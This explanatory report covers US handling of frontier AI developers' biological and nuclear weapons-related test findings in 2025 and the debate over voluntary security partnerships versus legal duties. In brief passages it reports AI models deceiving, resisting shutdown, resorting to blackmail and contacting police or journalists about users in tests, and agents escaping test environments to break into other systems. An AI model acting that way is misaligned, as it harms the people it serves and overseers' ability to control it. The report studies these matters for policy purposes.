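# How the US government handled AI developers' weapons-related findings in 2025: security partnerships in place of regulation

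## The agencies, agreements and findings involved

Companies that build the most capable AI models, called frontier models, test each new one for abilities that a user could turn to serious harm. A dangerous-capability finding is a result suggesting that a model could materially help someone build a weapon or do damage on that scale. Two American companies acted on such findings in 2025. Anthropic released its Claude Opus 4 model in May under stricter protections than it had used before. OpenAI took a similar step in July with ChatGPT Agent, a version of ChatGPT that can browse the web and run code by itself. Both companies were mainly worried about biological weapons, one of the categories officials abbreviate as CBRN (chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear).

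The US government dealt with weapons-related findings mainly by working with the companies. The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the Energy Department agency responsible for nuclear weapons and countering their spread, has had a partnership with Anthropic since February 2024. The partnership produced a nuclear classifier, an AI system that sorts harmful conversations from harmless ones. The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tests models under agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic. This cooperation, called the security channel here, is voluntary, and most of what the companies and agencies tell each other is not public.

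Dangerous-capability findings describe what a person could do with a model's help. In a misalignment finding, the model itself pursues goals during a test that its developers or users did not intend, for instance by deceiving or coercing someone. A single release can produce both kinds of finding. Anthropic's testing of Claude Opus 4 covered biological weapons as well as deception, self-preservation and blackmail.

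### Two findings from 2025

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy ties the company's safeguards to a scale of AI Safety Levels (ASL). The third level, ASL-3, requires tighter security against model theft and stronger barriers against misuse. A model needs these protections once it can significantly help people with basic scientific training, such as an undergraduate degree, to obtain, produce or deploy CBRN weapons. The fourth level concerns substantial help to state weapons programs.

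The most direct evidence on Claude Opus 4 came from an uplift trial, an experiment that compares how well people do a task with and without a model. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2025), the test report published with the model, groups of eight to ten people had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One group had only basic internet resources, and another also had Claude Opus 4 with its safeguards removed. The consulting firm Deloitte graded the plans. The internet group averaged 25% (±13 points) and the Claude group 63% (±13 points), about 2.5 times as high. Anthropic had decided beforehand that a ratio of 2.8 or less would keep risk acceptable and that 5 or more would mean significant additional risk.

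The result was therefore narrowly acceptable, but imprecise because the groups were so small. Dividing the bottom of one range by the top of the other, and then the reverse, gives ratios from about 1.3 to about 6.3, which include both of Anthropic's thresholds. Every participant also made at least one critical failure. Other tests were just as mixed. Claude Opus 4 scored 83% and 72% on two long virology exercises, where Anthropic treated scores under 50% as reassuring and scores over 80% as a sign that a model had reached ASL-3. Deloitte's biosecurity specialists did red-teaming (deliberately trying to make a system fail or do harm) and found substantially increased risk in parts of the path to a weapon, along with errors that would have stopped many would-be attackers.

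Anthropic ruled out the need for ASL-4 but could not clearly rule out the need for ASL-3. It had not established that the model had crossed the ASL-3 threshold. According to *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), Anthropic activated the ASL-3 protections anyway because it wanted them working before a model definitely needed them and expected to have to refine them in use. It also left open a return to ASL-2 if further testing showed the model to be less dangerous than feared.

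Anthropic's own tests for this decision covered only the biological part of CBRN. For chemical risks, it drew on analysis by CAISI, then still named the US AI Safety Institute, and by the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), which often tests the same models as CAISI. For nuclear and radiological risks, Anthropic ran no tests itself and relied on NNSA. To protect secret information, NNSA gives Anthropic only high-level metrics and guidance, and neither organization publishes the results. The new classifiers on Claude Opus 4 at launch also covered only biological weapons, though Anthropic was considering extending them.

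OpenAI used similar reasoning for ChatGPT Agent. Its Preparedness Framework, the counterpart of Anthropic's policy, sets a "High" threshold in biology and chemistry for models that could meaningfully help a novice create severe biological harm. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025), dated July 17, says the company lacked "definitive evidence" that the agent could do this but applied the High safeguards as a precaution. OpenAI explained that earlier models had already come close to the threshold, and that a series of small improvements could take a model past it even if no single improvement looked important.

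The test results were mixed. SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies biological risks, gave the agent ten very hard questions that required finding obscure scientific papers. It answered four, while OpenAI's earlier o3 model averaged one and a half. The agent did no better than o3 on 15 virology questions that o3 usually failed. Seven outside experts each spent three to five hours with a version that had no safeguards and rated its factual answers close to specialist level. They also found mistakes that could waste months of a semi-experienced person's work and thousands of dollars, and they thought beginners would still need laboratory skill. Specialists at the contractor Signature Science found that the agent gave no significant help with designing new biological threats beyond what existing resources offer.

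Both companies tightened safeguards because their tests could no longer confidently rule out that their products would let a novice make a weapon. Neither had shown that its product would do so. Each company set its own thresholds and made its own decisions, but the American and British institutes tested Claude Opus 4 before release, and Anthropic committed to sending both institutes a minimally redacted copy of its capability report.

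### The reporting duty and its end

The US government had begun to take a different approach eighteen months before Claude Opus 4, when President Joe Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on AI on October 30, 2023. In section 4.2 (Federal Register, 2023), he told the Secretary of Commerce to require reports from any company developing, or intending to develop, a "dual-use foundation model", roughly a large general-purpose model that performs well at tasks posing a serious risk to security, the economy or public health.

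Companies had to describe their training activities and how they protected them. They also had to report who owned and held the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), how they guarded the weights, the results of red-team tests, and the steps they took in response. Until the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a Commerce agency, wrote guidance on such testing, the reports had to include any red-teaming on four subjects: biological weapons in the hands of non-state actors, the discovery and exploitation of software flaws, the use of software to influence real or virtual events, and a model's ability to copy itself. Chemical and nuclear weapons were not on that interim list. Owners of very large computing clusters also had to report those clusters.

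The duty applied from a threshold of 10^26 operations used in training, or 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences. A senior official said at the time that no system then on the market would meet the threshold, the trade publication CIO Dive reported. Section 4.2 required developers to inform the government but did not let it approve or block a release.

The order drew its legal force from the Defense Production Act, which lets the president demand information from industry for national defense. On January 26, 2024, Commerce's Bureau of Industry and Security used that power to send a mandatory survey to the companies it had identified as developing or planning such models. In September it proposed a permanent rule (Federal Register, 2024). Developers would notify the bureau every quarter of relevant work done in that quarter or planned for the following six months, and would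 have 30 days to answer its follow-up questions. The bureau would keep the answers confidential, so the public would have learned little about any particular model even under the mandatory scheme.

The bureau took comments until October 11, 2024. The rule was still a proposal a month later, according to *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024), an entry in AGORA, a database of AI laws and policies. No final version appears to have followed. On January 20, 2025, the first day of his second term, President Donald Trump revoked Order 14110 through *Executive Order 14148* (2025); a note in the U.S. Code records the revocation. This removed the instruction behind the proposed rule but could not repeal the Defense Production Act, which is an act of Congress.

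Three days later Trump signed another order. According to the summary in AGORA's *Executive Order on Removing Barriers To American Leadership In Artificial Intelligence* (2025), he called for an AI action plan and a review of policies stemming from Order 14110, and officials were to suspend or revise any that conflicted with the new approach. When Anthropic and OpenAI made their announcements that spring and summer, the 2023 duty to report such results to Commerce no longer existed.

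### The voluntary strand: agreements, a memorandum and a taskforce

Voluntary cooperation had developed alongside the reporting duty and continued after that duty ended. Part of its basis was Order 14110, in which Biden told the Energy Department to build tools for judging whether AI systems could produce nuclear, biological, chemical or other threats, and to develop guardrails that reduce those risks. The order told the department to consult private AI laboratories as appropriate, but did not give it a right to test their models.

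In August 2024 the US AI Safety Institute, a small body that the Commerce Department had set up within NIST, signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic. The agreements gave the institute access to each company's major new models before and after public release, and provided for joint research on measuring and reducing risks. The institute had no power to require access or stop a launch. Access before release allowed pre-deployment evaluation, in which an outside body tests a model before the public can use it, as happened with Claude Opus 4 in 2025.

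Biden's national security memorandum on AI, issued in October 2024, turned this practice into instructions to the agencies. It made the institute the government's main point of contact for private developers on voluntary testing and told it to seek early tests of at least two frontier models before their release. It told the Energy Department, acting mainly through NNSA, to develop the ability to test models quickly and systematically for nuclear and radiological risks, including in classified settings. The work was split this way because nuclear testers have to know which answers about building a weapon are correct, and much of that knowledge is secret by law.

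The memorandum's status in 2025 is less clear. Trump did not revoke it by name in January. But the law firm Covington's *The White House Sets Forth Vision for AI Procurement and Deployment* (2025) lists it among the steps by which the Biden administration carried forward the safety-focused approach of the 2023 order, which would seem to put it within the review that Trump had ordered. The work it assigned continued regardless. NNSA kept its partnership with Anthropic, and the Commerce institute kept testing models.

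The memorandum also led to the Testing Risks of AI for National Security (TRAINS) Taskforce, an interagency group that the institute announced on November 20, 2024 and chaired. According to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce*, the first members came from the Defense Department, including the National Security Agency; the Energy Department; the Department of Homeland Security, including its cybersecurity agency; and the National Institutes of Health. They were to work together to develop new tests, assess national security risks and run red-teaming exercises. Their work would cover nuclear and radiological security, chemical and biological security, cybersecurity, critical infrastructure and conventional military capabilities.

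The Energy Department brought ten of its national laboratories into TRAINS, including Los Alamos, Lawrence Livermore and Sandia, which design the country's nuclear weapons. The U.S. Department of Energy's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce* (2024) names all ten. The main attraction for the AI Safety Institute, a small body in a standards agency whose staff understood AI models, was the other members' weapons expertise. TRAINS survived the change of administration, and by May 2026 it had participants from more than ten agencies.

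### From AI Safety Institute to CAISI

In June 2025 Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, dropping "Safety" from the name. In the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick*, he said that censorship and regulation had too often been "used under the guise of national security". The renamed center continued much of the institute's work.

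Lutnick gave CAISI six tasks:

- developing guidelines for the security of AI systems and helping industry write voluntary standards;
- making voluntary agreements with developers and evaluators, and leading unclassified evaluations of capabilities that may threaten national security;
- assessing American and adversary AI systems, the adoption of foreign ones and the state of international competition;
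- looking for security flaws and foreign influence in adversaries' systems, including hidden backdoors;
- coordinating with the Defense, Energy and Homeland Security departments, the intelligence agencies and the White House science office;
- representing US interests abroad against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology by foreign governments.

The second task continues the work of 2024, and CAISI also took over as industry's main point of contact. The new leadership wanted it to pay particular attention to foreign systems and to resist foreign regulation.

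CAISI was to focus its evaluations on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". Lutnick did not define "demonstrable risks", but the plain meaning is risks that a test can show, as opposed to those based on forecasts or theory. The examples omit nuclear weapons, which fits a center limited to unclassified work. They also omit models acting against their developers' wishes, although "such as" leaves the list open. The two findings of 2025 do not quite fit the wording, because both companies had measured abilities relevant to biological weapons but neither had demonstrated the degree of help described in its own threshold.

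The center has since changed its name again, and its NIST page is now titled *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*. "Super intelligence" is the administration's new term for AI. The page's task list matches the 2025 list almost word for word. The older abbreviation, CAISI, is still more familiar.

The White House set out its wider policy in the *2025 AI Action Plan* (AGORA, 2025) on July 23, 2025, six days after OpenAI released ChatGPT Agent. The plan's opening pages dismiss Order 14110 as the forerunner of "an onerous regulatory regime", but a much later section on evaluating national security risks in frontier models warns that the most powerful systems may soon pose new risks in cyberattacks and in the development of CBRN weapons and explosives. Because American companies lead the field, dangers in their models are likely to preview what foreign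 adversaries will soon have. On this reasoning, testing American models provides intelligence about other countries as well as a check on domestic products.

The four recommendations are all addressed to government bodies, and none would require a developer to submit a model, report a result or delay a release. Under them, CAISI would lead evaluations of frontier systems "in partnership with frontier AI developers", with help from agencies that have expertise in CBRN and cyber risks. It would also examine adversaries' systems for backdoors and other malicious behavior. Federal agencies would prioritize recruiting leading AI researchers, and CAISI, the national security agencies and research institutions would keep their tests up to date.

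### Agreement, contract and legal duty

A company such as Anthropic can be a testing partner of the federal government, a supplier to it and a subject of its regulation, sometimes all in the same month. These relationships differ in who has to take part and what happens when someone refuses, though news coverage tends to treat them as the same.

Under a voluntary agreement, a developer chooses to let an agency test its models. The 2024 agreements with Commerce and Anthropic's partnership with NNSA are both voluntary. The terms may be detailed and may bind both sides to secrecy, but a company that never signs has broken no rule. An agency can tell a developer that a model looks dangerous, but it cannot use the agreement to keep that model off the market. Government testing of a model also does not mean that the government has approved it.

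Under a procurement contract, the government pays for a product or service, and either side can enforce the terms. The government can use its buying power to set conditions. In the Action Plan, for example, the White House recommended contracting only with developers of language models who ensure that their systems are free from "top-down ideological bias". Such conditions apply only to companies that want federal business. A purchase also gives the agency no right to see a developer's results on biological weapons unless the contract provides for it.

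A legal duty applies to everyone who meets its definition, whether or not they have signed an agreement or sold anything. The survey of January 2024 imposed such a duty on the companies that received it, and the Defense Production Act gave the government powers to issue subpoenas, inspect records and take sworn testimony to enforce it. A duty can also be narrow, as this one was, since it required companies to provide information but gave the government no power over releases. A licensing system, under which a company needs permission before it can offer a model, would go much further.

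In June 2026 Trump signed an order that encourages but does not require developers to give the government access to their most advanced models 30 days before public release. An outline of an earlier version had asked for 90 days, but the White House dropped that version two weeks before the signing, after companies complained of overregulation. The signed order also forbids federal agencies from imposing licensing or preclearance requirements on AI products (Defense One, 2026).

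## The case for cooperation instead of regulation

People who favor the security channel make two claims that are easy to confuse. The first is that AI developers and government testers should work together, whatever else the law requires. The second, stronger claim is that this voluntary work should replace legal duties such as the 2023 reporting requirement. Someone can want NNSA to keep testing Claude and also want a law that makes every large developer disclose its results, as some of the channel's main supporters did in 2025.

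Trump administration officials wanted to protect national security without slowing American companies, and they argued for cooperation mostly by objecting to regulation. Developers and NNSA officials mostly argued that working together is valuable because each side has something the other needs.

### Security without slowing American companies

The administration's argument started with international competition. The president's science adviser Michael Kratsios, AI adviser David Sacks, and acting national security adviser Marco Rubio signed the introduction to the White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025). They wrote that whoever has the largest AI ecosystem will set global standards and gain economically and militarily. They also quoted Vice President JD Vance's warning, in a Paris speech that February, that onerous regulation would "unfairly benefit incumbents" and paralyze a promising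 technology. Large companies can usually absorb compliance costs more easily than start-ups can.

The three officials accepted that the government must prevent the misuse and theft of AI and watch for "emerging and unforeseen risks". Voluntary testing lets officials learn what a model can do without making companies wait for permission to release it. Howard Lutnick made a similar promise in the US Department of Commerce statement that renamed CAISI. "Innovators will no longer be limited by these standards," he said, but CAISI would make sure that their systems "remain secure to our national security standards". Carvao (2025), writing the day after the announcement, called this language "somewhat contradictory". It makes more sense if the government helps companies meet the standards instead of forcing them to. NIST later described CAISI's work this way, as assistance to American developers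 that protects "American AI innovations".

The burden of regulation is a reason to choose cooperation over law, but how strong a reason depends on the rule. A licensing system could delay a release for months. Reporting the results of tests a company has already run takes much less effort, and the 2023 duty mostly required that. The White House objected that Order 14110 "foreshadowed" a burdensome regime, a complaint more about where the duty might lead than about what it required.

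The White House did favor compulsion in screening orders for synthetic DNA and RNA. A person needs one of these to make a pathogen from a digital design, and suppliers can check both the order and the customer. The plan recommends that every institution with federal research funding use suppliers that do so, and that the government enforce this "rather than relying on voluntary attestation". The White House therefore judged promises too weak for one step in making a biological weapon, but relied on them for AI models that might help with other steps. It could answer that screening is better understood than model testing, but the plan says only that AI is "far too important to smother in bureaucracy at this early stage". The plan also suggests that regulators explore, over time, how to use model tests when they apply existing law, so the objection to regulation seems to be partly about timing.

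### Testing American models to learn about adversaries

The White House also argued that testing American models shows agencies what adversaries will soon have. As long as American companies lead, agencies that find a dangerous ability early have time to prepare. This reason for testing holds whatever one's view of regulation.

A similar idea had circulated before Trump took office. *Defense Against the AI Dark Arts* (Zelikow, Cuéllar and colleagues, 2024), an essay co-written by the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, argued that checking the safety of private companies' products was too narrow an agenda. It said the United States and its partners also had to prepare for "what the worst people in the world might do" with the most advanced models.

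If this argument is right, the government should test a model even when its developer has excellent safeguards, because the safeguards on Claude do not restrain a foreign model with the same abilities. It should also test versions with the safeguards removed, since an adversary's copy may have none. But the argument does not require testing to be voluntary. A government that wants early warning has reason to test every leading American model, even if its developer would prefer not to take part.

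The preview argument supports cooperation in place of law only if legal duties would slow American companies and shrink their lead, because testing American models would give little or no warning if that lead disappeared. A heavy licensing system could plausibly slow companies this way, but the White House offered no estimate of how much a lighter duty would slow them. The plan also provides for another source of warning by telling the intelligence agencies, the Energy Department and CAISI to collect information on foreign AI projects. Oliver Guest, a researcher at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), called this critical because the Chinese developer DeepSeek seemed to have caught many policymakers "completely off guard".

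### What each side has that the other lacks

Anthropic and NNSA made the case for cooperation before the change of administration. NNSA staff had been red-teaming Claude in a top secret environment since April 2024, which Anthropic believed was a first for a frontier model. In Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024), Marina Favaro, who led Anthropic's national security policy, said that industry leads in developing frontier models but the government has "unique expertise" for judging certain security risks. Wendin Smith, a senior NNSA counterterrorism and counterproliferation official, said her agency was "uniquely situated to support this type of evaluation".

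The nuclear classifier is the clearest example of this exchange. According to Anthropic, NNSA staff spent a year red-teaming Claude models, then drew up a list of indicators that distinguish a worrying conversation about weapons development from a harmless one about nuclear energy, medicine or policy. NNSA prepared the list at a classification level that allowed it to be shared with Anthropic, whose staff used it to build the classifier.

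NNSA and Anthropic still had to check that the classifier worked. NNSA could not share its secrets and Anthropic had to protect its users' conversations, so Anthropic took example prompts from NNSA and generated hundreds of artificial test cases, some worrying and some harmless. It ran them through the classifier and sent the results to NNSA, whose staff confirmed that the scores matched the correct labels. The two sides then refined the classifier and repeated the process. Anthropic said the differences between a security agency and a private company were harder to overcome than the technical problems.

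Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* (2025) reported on August 21 that Anthropic would share its approach through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. Anthropic hoped other developers would build similar safeguards with NNSA and presented the project as a model of "voluntary public-private cooperation" for other areas of national security.

This is a strong argument for cooperation. Anthropic could not have known which technical details matter most without NNSA, which in turn needed Anthropic to run a classifier on Claude. But this is not an argument against a legal duty, because a company that had to report its tests for nuclear risk to the government would still need NNSA's help to design good ones. A law could also make that help more widely available, for example by requiring every large developer to run an NNSA-approved safeguard.

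The argument is strongest for nuclear weapons, because the law keeps so much of the relevant knowledge secret. Much of the expertise in biology lies outside government, and in 2025 both Anthropic and OpenAI hired private specialists to test for biological risks. Government testers still have useful skills in other fields. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) lists cybersecurity, intelligence analysis and threat modeling (working out how an attacker would proceed). But a private firm can hire people with this experience, whereas it cannot get access to weapons secrets by hiring.

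Cooperation benefits both governments and developers. OpenAI wrote in *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI* (2025) that it draws on governments' security expertise and in return shows them the state of the technology. The UK AI Security Institute likewise said that its work with developers was meant to improve governments' understanding of AI's risks and to help companies secure their systems.

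### Secrecy, speed and access

Supporters also argue that some findings are too dangerous to publish. A description of how a tester got a model to reveal weapons information would show others how to do the same, at least until the developer fixes the problem. Anthropic withheld the results of its first NNSA tests for this reason, though it told Axios that it planned to share findings with scientific laboratories and other organizations so they could run their own tests. The danger is real and justifies confidentiality, but regulation can also keep findings confidential. Commerce's proposed reporting rule of 2024 would have kept companies' answers confidential, and Anthropic's proposal for a transparency law would let companies redact information that could compromise public safety.

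Speed is a better argument against some kinds of law. Anthropic warned in *The need for transparency in Frontier AI* (2025) that rigid government standards would be counterproductive because evaluation methods go out of date within months. Voluntary partners can change what they test as soon as they agree to. In July 2025, for instance, OpenAI and CAISI extended their work from measuring what models can do to attacking the security of the newly released ChatGPT Agent. By contrast, Commerce still had not finished its permanent reporting rule when Trump revoked the order behind it, almost fifteen months after Biden signed that order.

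Supporters of voluntary work tend to leave out that Commerce sent its first mandatory survey within three months of Biden's order, while the voluntary agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic took until August 2024. A government can compel companies quickly when Congress has already given it the power. Speed is therefore a good reason to keep detailed test methods out of legislation, but a much weaker reason to oppose a law that requires companies to disclose their results and lets them choose the methods. Companies can also easily abandon terms that are easy to change, and Anthropic wanted disclosure written into law partly so that companies "could not" withdraw it as their models became more powerful.

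The argument most relevant to replacing law is that a company may show testers much more if it regards them as partners. If it fears a fine or a blocked release, it may let its lawyers decide what they see. Anthropic gave CAISI and UK AISI unfinished safeguards, versions of its models with and without protections, internal documents on known weaknesses and direct access to its classifiers' scores. The teams were in touch every day at critical times. OpenAI gave CAISI early access to ChatGPT Agent and gave UK AISI more, including the written reasoning of its internal safety monitors and the chance to test with account bans switched off. OpenAI argued that ongoing work of this kind is more valuable than single tests before a release.

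This goes well beyond the 2023 duty, which required companies to report on their red-teaming but not to hand over a model. But neither company said it would have given a regulator less. The timing of the partnerships also suggests that the two approaches can coexist. NNSA began testing Claude, and Commerce signed its agreements with both companies, while Order 14110 was in force and another part of Commerce was demanding reports under it. A light reporting duty evidently did not deter the companies. The events of 2024 and 2025 do not show whether they would have been as open if the testers themselves could block a release.

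The companies also had commercial reasons to cooperate. The national security advisory council that Anthropic (2025) announced in August included two former heads of NNSA. In the same announcement, the company mentioned a $200 million agreement with the Defense Department and its offer to provide Claude to all three branches of government for $1. OpenAI had contracts with the Treasury and NASA, among others. If the companies opened their systems partly to win the trust of a large customer, they would still have that motive under a reporting law.

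### Supporters who also wanted legislation

Anthropic praised the partnerships more than any other developer, but it also wanted transparency rules. Its proposal of July 7, 2025 would apply only to the largest developers, with possible cutoffs of about $100 million in annual revenue or $1 billion in annual research or capital spending. Each would have to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, including those from CBRN weapons and from models that act autonomously in ways nobody intended, and a summary of its tests with each release. The proposal would make it illegal to lie about compliance but does not include a licensing step.

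When the Action Plan came out two weeks later, Anthropic welcomed its support for CAISI and urged the administration to keep investing in the center. But it "would have liked to see the report do more" on public reporting by developers. It preferred a single national standard but opposed proposals to block state laws if the federal government failed to act. On September 8, Anthropic (2025) endorsed SB 53, California's bill on frontier AI, saying that advances in AI "won't wait for consensus in Washington". Four days later, it published an account of how well its voluntary work with CAISI was going. In *Sharing our compliance framework for California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act* (2025), Anthropic explained that the California law gives developers flexibility in how they carry out safety measures. It opposed rigid federal standards because it wanted to preserve that flexibility.

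Both companies have since called for more government involvement. Anthropic wrote in its 2026 *Policy on the AI Exponential* that transparency alone is "no longer sufficient" and that governments need a larger role. OpenAI has backed federal legislation that would strengthen CAISI and have it lead testing of the most advanced systems.

Many policy analysts were relieved that the testing had survived. Axios had described the future of the partnerships as unclear after Trump's election, and Vance had told the Paris audience only months before the Action Plan that he was not there to talk about AI safety. MacKenzie's *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation* quoted Brad Carson, president of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, who welcomed the "continuation of the Institute's core mission under a new name" and saw bipartisan support behind it. Two IAPS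 researchers, Shaun Ee and Joe O'Brien, counted 17 mentions of CAISI in the Action Plan and noted that its existence had been uncertain until about six weeks earlier. The law firm Steptoe noted that the plan keeps many familiar AI safety ideas, such as model evaluation and AI control, by tying them to national security.

Few of these analysts thought continuity was enough. Carson asked lawmakers to give CAISI "sufficient resources and authority". Bullock (2025), in *Ten Highlights of the White House's AI Action Plan*, put the section on testing frontier models first among the plan's strengths and said the government needs legal powers as well as staff and expertise to guard against the risks. Ee and O'Brien noted that no statute established CAISI. Their colleague Oscar Delaney found the plan light on transparency from American developers and suggested legal protection for whistleblowers.

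The R Street Institute's *Cyber and National Security Implications of America's AI Action Plan* was closer to the administration's position. The free-market think tank welcomed close coordination with developers without asking for new duties on them, and called for "flexible, risk-based solutions". But it warned that the plan's success would depend on whether the people responsible kept up the work.

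## The case for legal duties and the case that the partnerships are misplaced

Two groups of critics objected to the 2025 arrangement, and they also disagree strongly with each other. One group thinks the weapons risk is real and the testing useful, but wants the law to cover both. The other doubts that chatbots pose the risk the companies describe, and thinks the partnerships themselves cause harm. The second group's best-known member is Heidy Khlaaf, who has a background in nuclear safety and is chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, a research organization critical of the AI industry.

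### Testing that nobody has to accept or act on

A developer can decline to join the voluntary agreements, withdraw after signing, or ignore a test result. It can also keep sending models to testers while withholding the versions and documents they most need. The agreements also do not require CAISI or NNSA to act on a worrying result, so an official who receives one may press the company for changes or do nothing.

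In November 2025 the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, published one of the fullest versions of this argument, *Prepared, Not Paralyzed* by Egan, Michaels and Withers. The three share much of the administration's dislike of heavy regulation, so their doubts about relying on goodwill carry some weight. They wrote that the voluntary arrangements "have worked so far" but that participation was uneven and "could end". They expected the arrangements to become harder to sustain as models improve. A promise to guard against biological weapons is easy to keep while no model can help anyone make one, but once models can nearly do so, keeping it may require expensive safeguards or a delayed launch while competitors press ahead.

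Google had already been slow to keep such a promise. At a 2024 summit in Seoul, the company agreed to report publicly on what its systems can do and how outside groups, including governments, had helped assess the risks. In 2025 it released Gemini 2.5 Pro without that documentation. It published a brief summary three weeks later and a fuller safety evaluation more than a month after launch. Sixty British parliamentarians complained, but they could do little else because the commitment was voluntary.

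A company that reports problems may also look worse than one that keeps quiet. Anthropic drew criticism for disclosing that Claude Opus 4, when encouraged to take initiative in tests, often tried to report users' serious misconduct to the police or journalists. Later tests found similar behavior in several other leading models. Egan and colleagues also say an unnamed frontier developer reportedly received legal advice not to work with the government on CBRN assessments because of possible liability and regulation.

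Both sides can use that story. Supporters of voluntary work can cite it as evidence that the threat of regulation makes companies secretive. But developers worry about disclosure even without a reporting law, because officials might regulate later and injured people might sue. A law could ease the problem by requiring every large developer to take part, so that none stands out for being candid, and by protecting companies from some consequences of their disclosures. The CNAS researchers suggested that the White House science office look into liability protections for this purpose.

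They mainly proposed that the science office and CAISI plan for compulsory information sharing and testing "in case voluntary mechanisms prove inadequate". That planning would include finding a legal basis. Biden had relied on section 705 of the Defense Production Act, which agencies used for 17 industrial assessments between 2018 and 2024, and critics said he had stretched a defense law to cover peacetime regulation. Most of the act needs periodic renewal. Those provisions lapsed on September 30, 2025, and Congress had not renewed them by November 1. A president who wanted to restore the 2023 duty that autumn might have had no legal authority to do so.

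Holding a mandate in reserve works only if someone notices when voluntary reporting has failed. CAISI cannot easily tell a developer with nothing to report from one that is withholding a finding. Egan and colleagues partly address this by recommending protection for whistleblowers. In May 2025, Senator Chuck Grassley and Representative Jay Obernolte introduced a bill to protect employees who report a company's failure to respond to a "substantial and specific danger", but it was still in committee that November.

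Other critics wanted legal duties immediately, especially after AI agents escaped their test environments and broke into other companies' systems in the summer of 2026. That September, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) joined Consumer Reports, Public Citizen and other groups in a letter to Senate leaders. The groups called the companies' latest transparency commitments a step forward, but said they reach "only as far as tech companies will allow". They asked for government-set safety standards and mandatory, independent audits. In *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*, California senator Schiff (2026) favored independent monitors inside the companies and argued that only legislation could make every company accept them.

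A statute would also restrain the government. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, argued that officials had begun taking improvised action against AI companies without due process, and that this was itself a reason to legislate. A developer may be better off if the agency it faces has clearly defined powers and it can appeal the agency's decisions.

### What the federal bills would require

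In 2025, Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal proposed a statutory alternative, a bill that would have created a testing program in the Energy Department. According to Nextgov's *Senators propose federal approval framework for advanced AI systems going to market* (2025), a developer could not have sold an advanced system across state or national borders until it met the program's safety criteria. Testing would have included red-teaming and third-party evaluations. The sponsors also wanted the program to inform later laws. U.S. Congress' *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025) describes the program's purpose as giving Congress the "empirical data, lessons, and insights" it needs for oversight.

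Three newer proposals were before Congress in early December 2026. The news site Transformer compared them that month in *The strongest AI bills yet*. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models, without overriding stronger state laws.

Representatives Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act on July 23, 2026. According to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026), the bill would give developers duties that depend on their size, including risk-management frameworks, independent audits, incident reports and model cards (short public descriptions of a model and its tests). The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank that praised the bill, noted that the government could suspend a model's development or deployment. The original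 version would also have displaced new state laws on audits, incident reports and risk disclosures. Trahan's revised version leaves stronger state laws in place but sets no binding federal safety standards.

Senator Adam Schiff announced the MONITOR Act on December 3. It would require developers to get approval before releasing advanced models, which makes it the closest of the three to a licensing system.

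The SAFE AI Act is still a discussion draft, which Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer released on December 2. Their outline included mandatory safety frameworks and incident reports, civil penalties and an emergency power to stop models that pose "a serious and immediate danger" (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). According to Transformer, the draft would also put government evaluators inside the companies and make developers liable when their models take unintended actions that harm third parties. Most of its measures would take 18 months to start.

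| Proposal | Power over testing | Power over release |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary agreements of 2024 | CAISI tests what the developer provides | None |
| FRONTIER Act (revised) | Government evaluations; independent audits in the July version | Government may block a dangerous model |
| MONITOR Act | Government evaluations | Developer needs approval first |
| SAFE AI Act (draft) | Government evaluators inside companies | Government may block a dangerous model and require limits on how fast capabilities grow |

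These powers would matter most when the evidence is unclear, as it was for Claude Opus 4. If the government could block dangerous models, officials would have to justify blocking one, so a model with unclear results would probably still be released. Requiring approval before release could hold the same model back, because the developer would have to show that it should be released. Under the voluntary agreements, Anthropic made the decision itself.

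Any of the three bills would make it harder for a developer to refuse testing or ignore a result. They would do less about agencies that fail to act, because officials allowed to block a model could still choose not to. The MONITOR Act's approval requirement comes closest to forcing a decision, since the developer could not release the model without approval.

A federal law could also be weaker than no law. In October 2026 Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating to lawmakers. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, judged it much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and thought it might make it legally harder to stop the release of a dangerous model than it already was. Supporters of a statutory basis therefore need to show what a given bill would let officials do.

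### Whether anyone can test well enough to legislate

The most serious reply to this first group of critics is that nobody yet knows how to write the test into law. AI testers have no agreed limit to compare their results with, as bridge inspectors do, and the companies' 2025 tests often supported different conclusions. Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI policy group Fathom, said in a statement collected by Capitol Releases that AI "is hard to measure" and moves faster than law. He still endorsed the FRONTIER Act, because he wants independent verifiers to compete under government oversight instead of rules fixed in advance.

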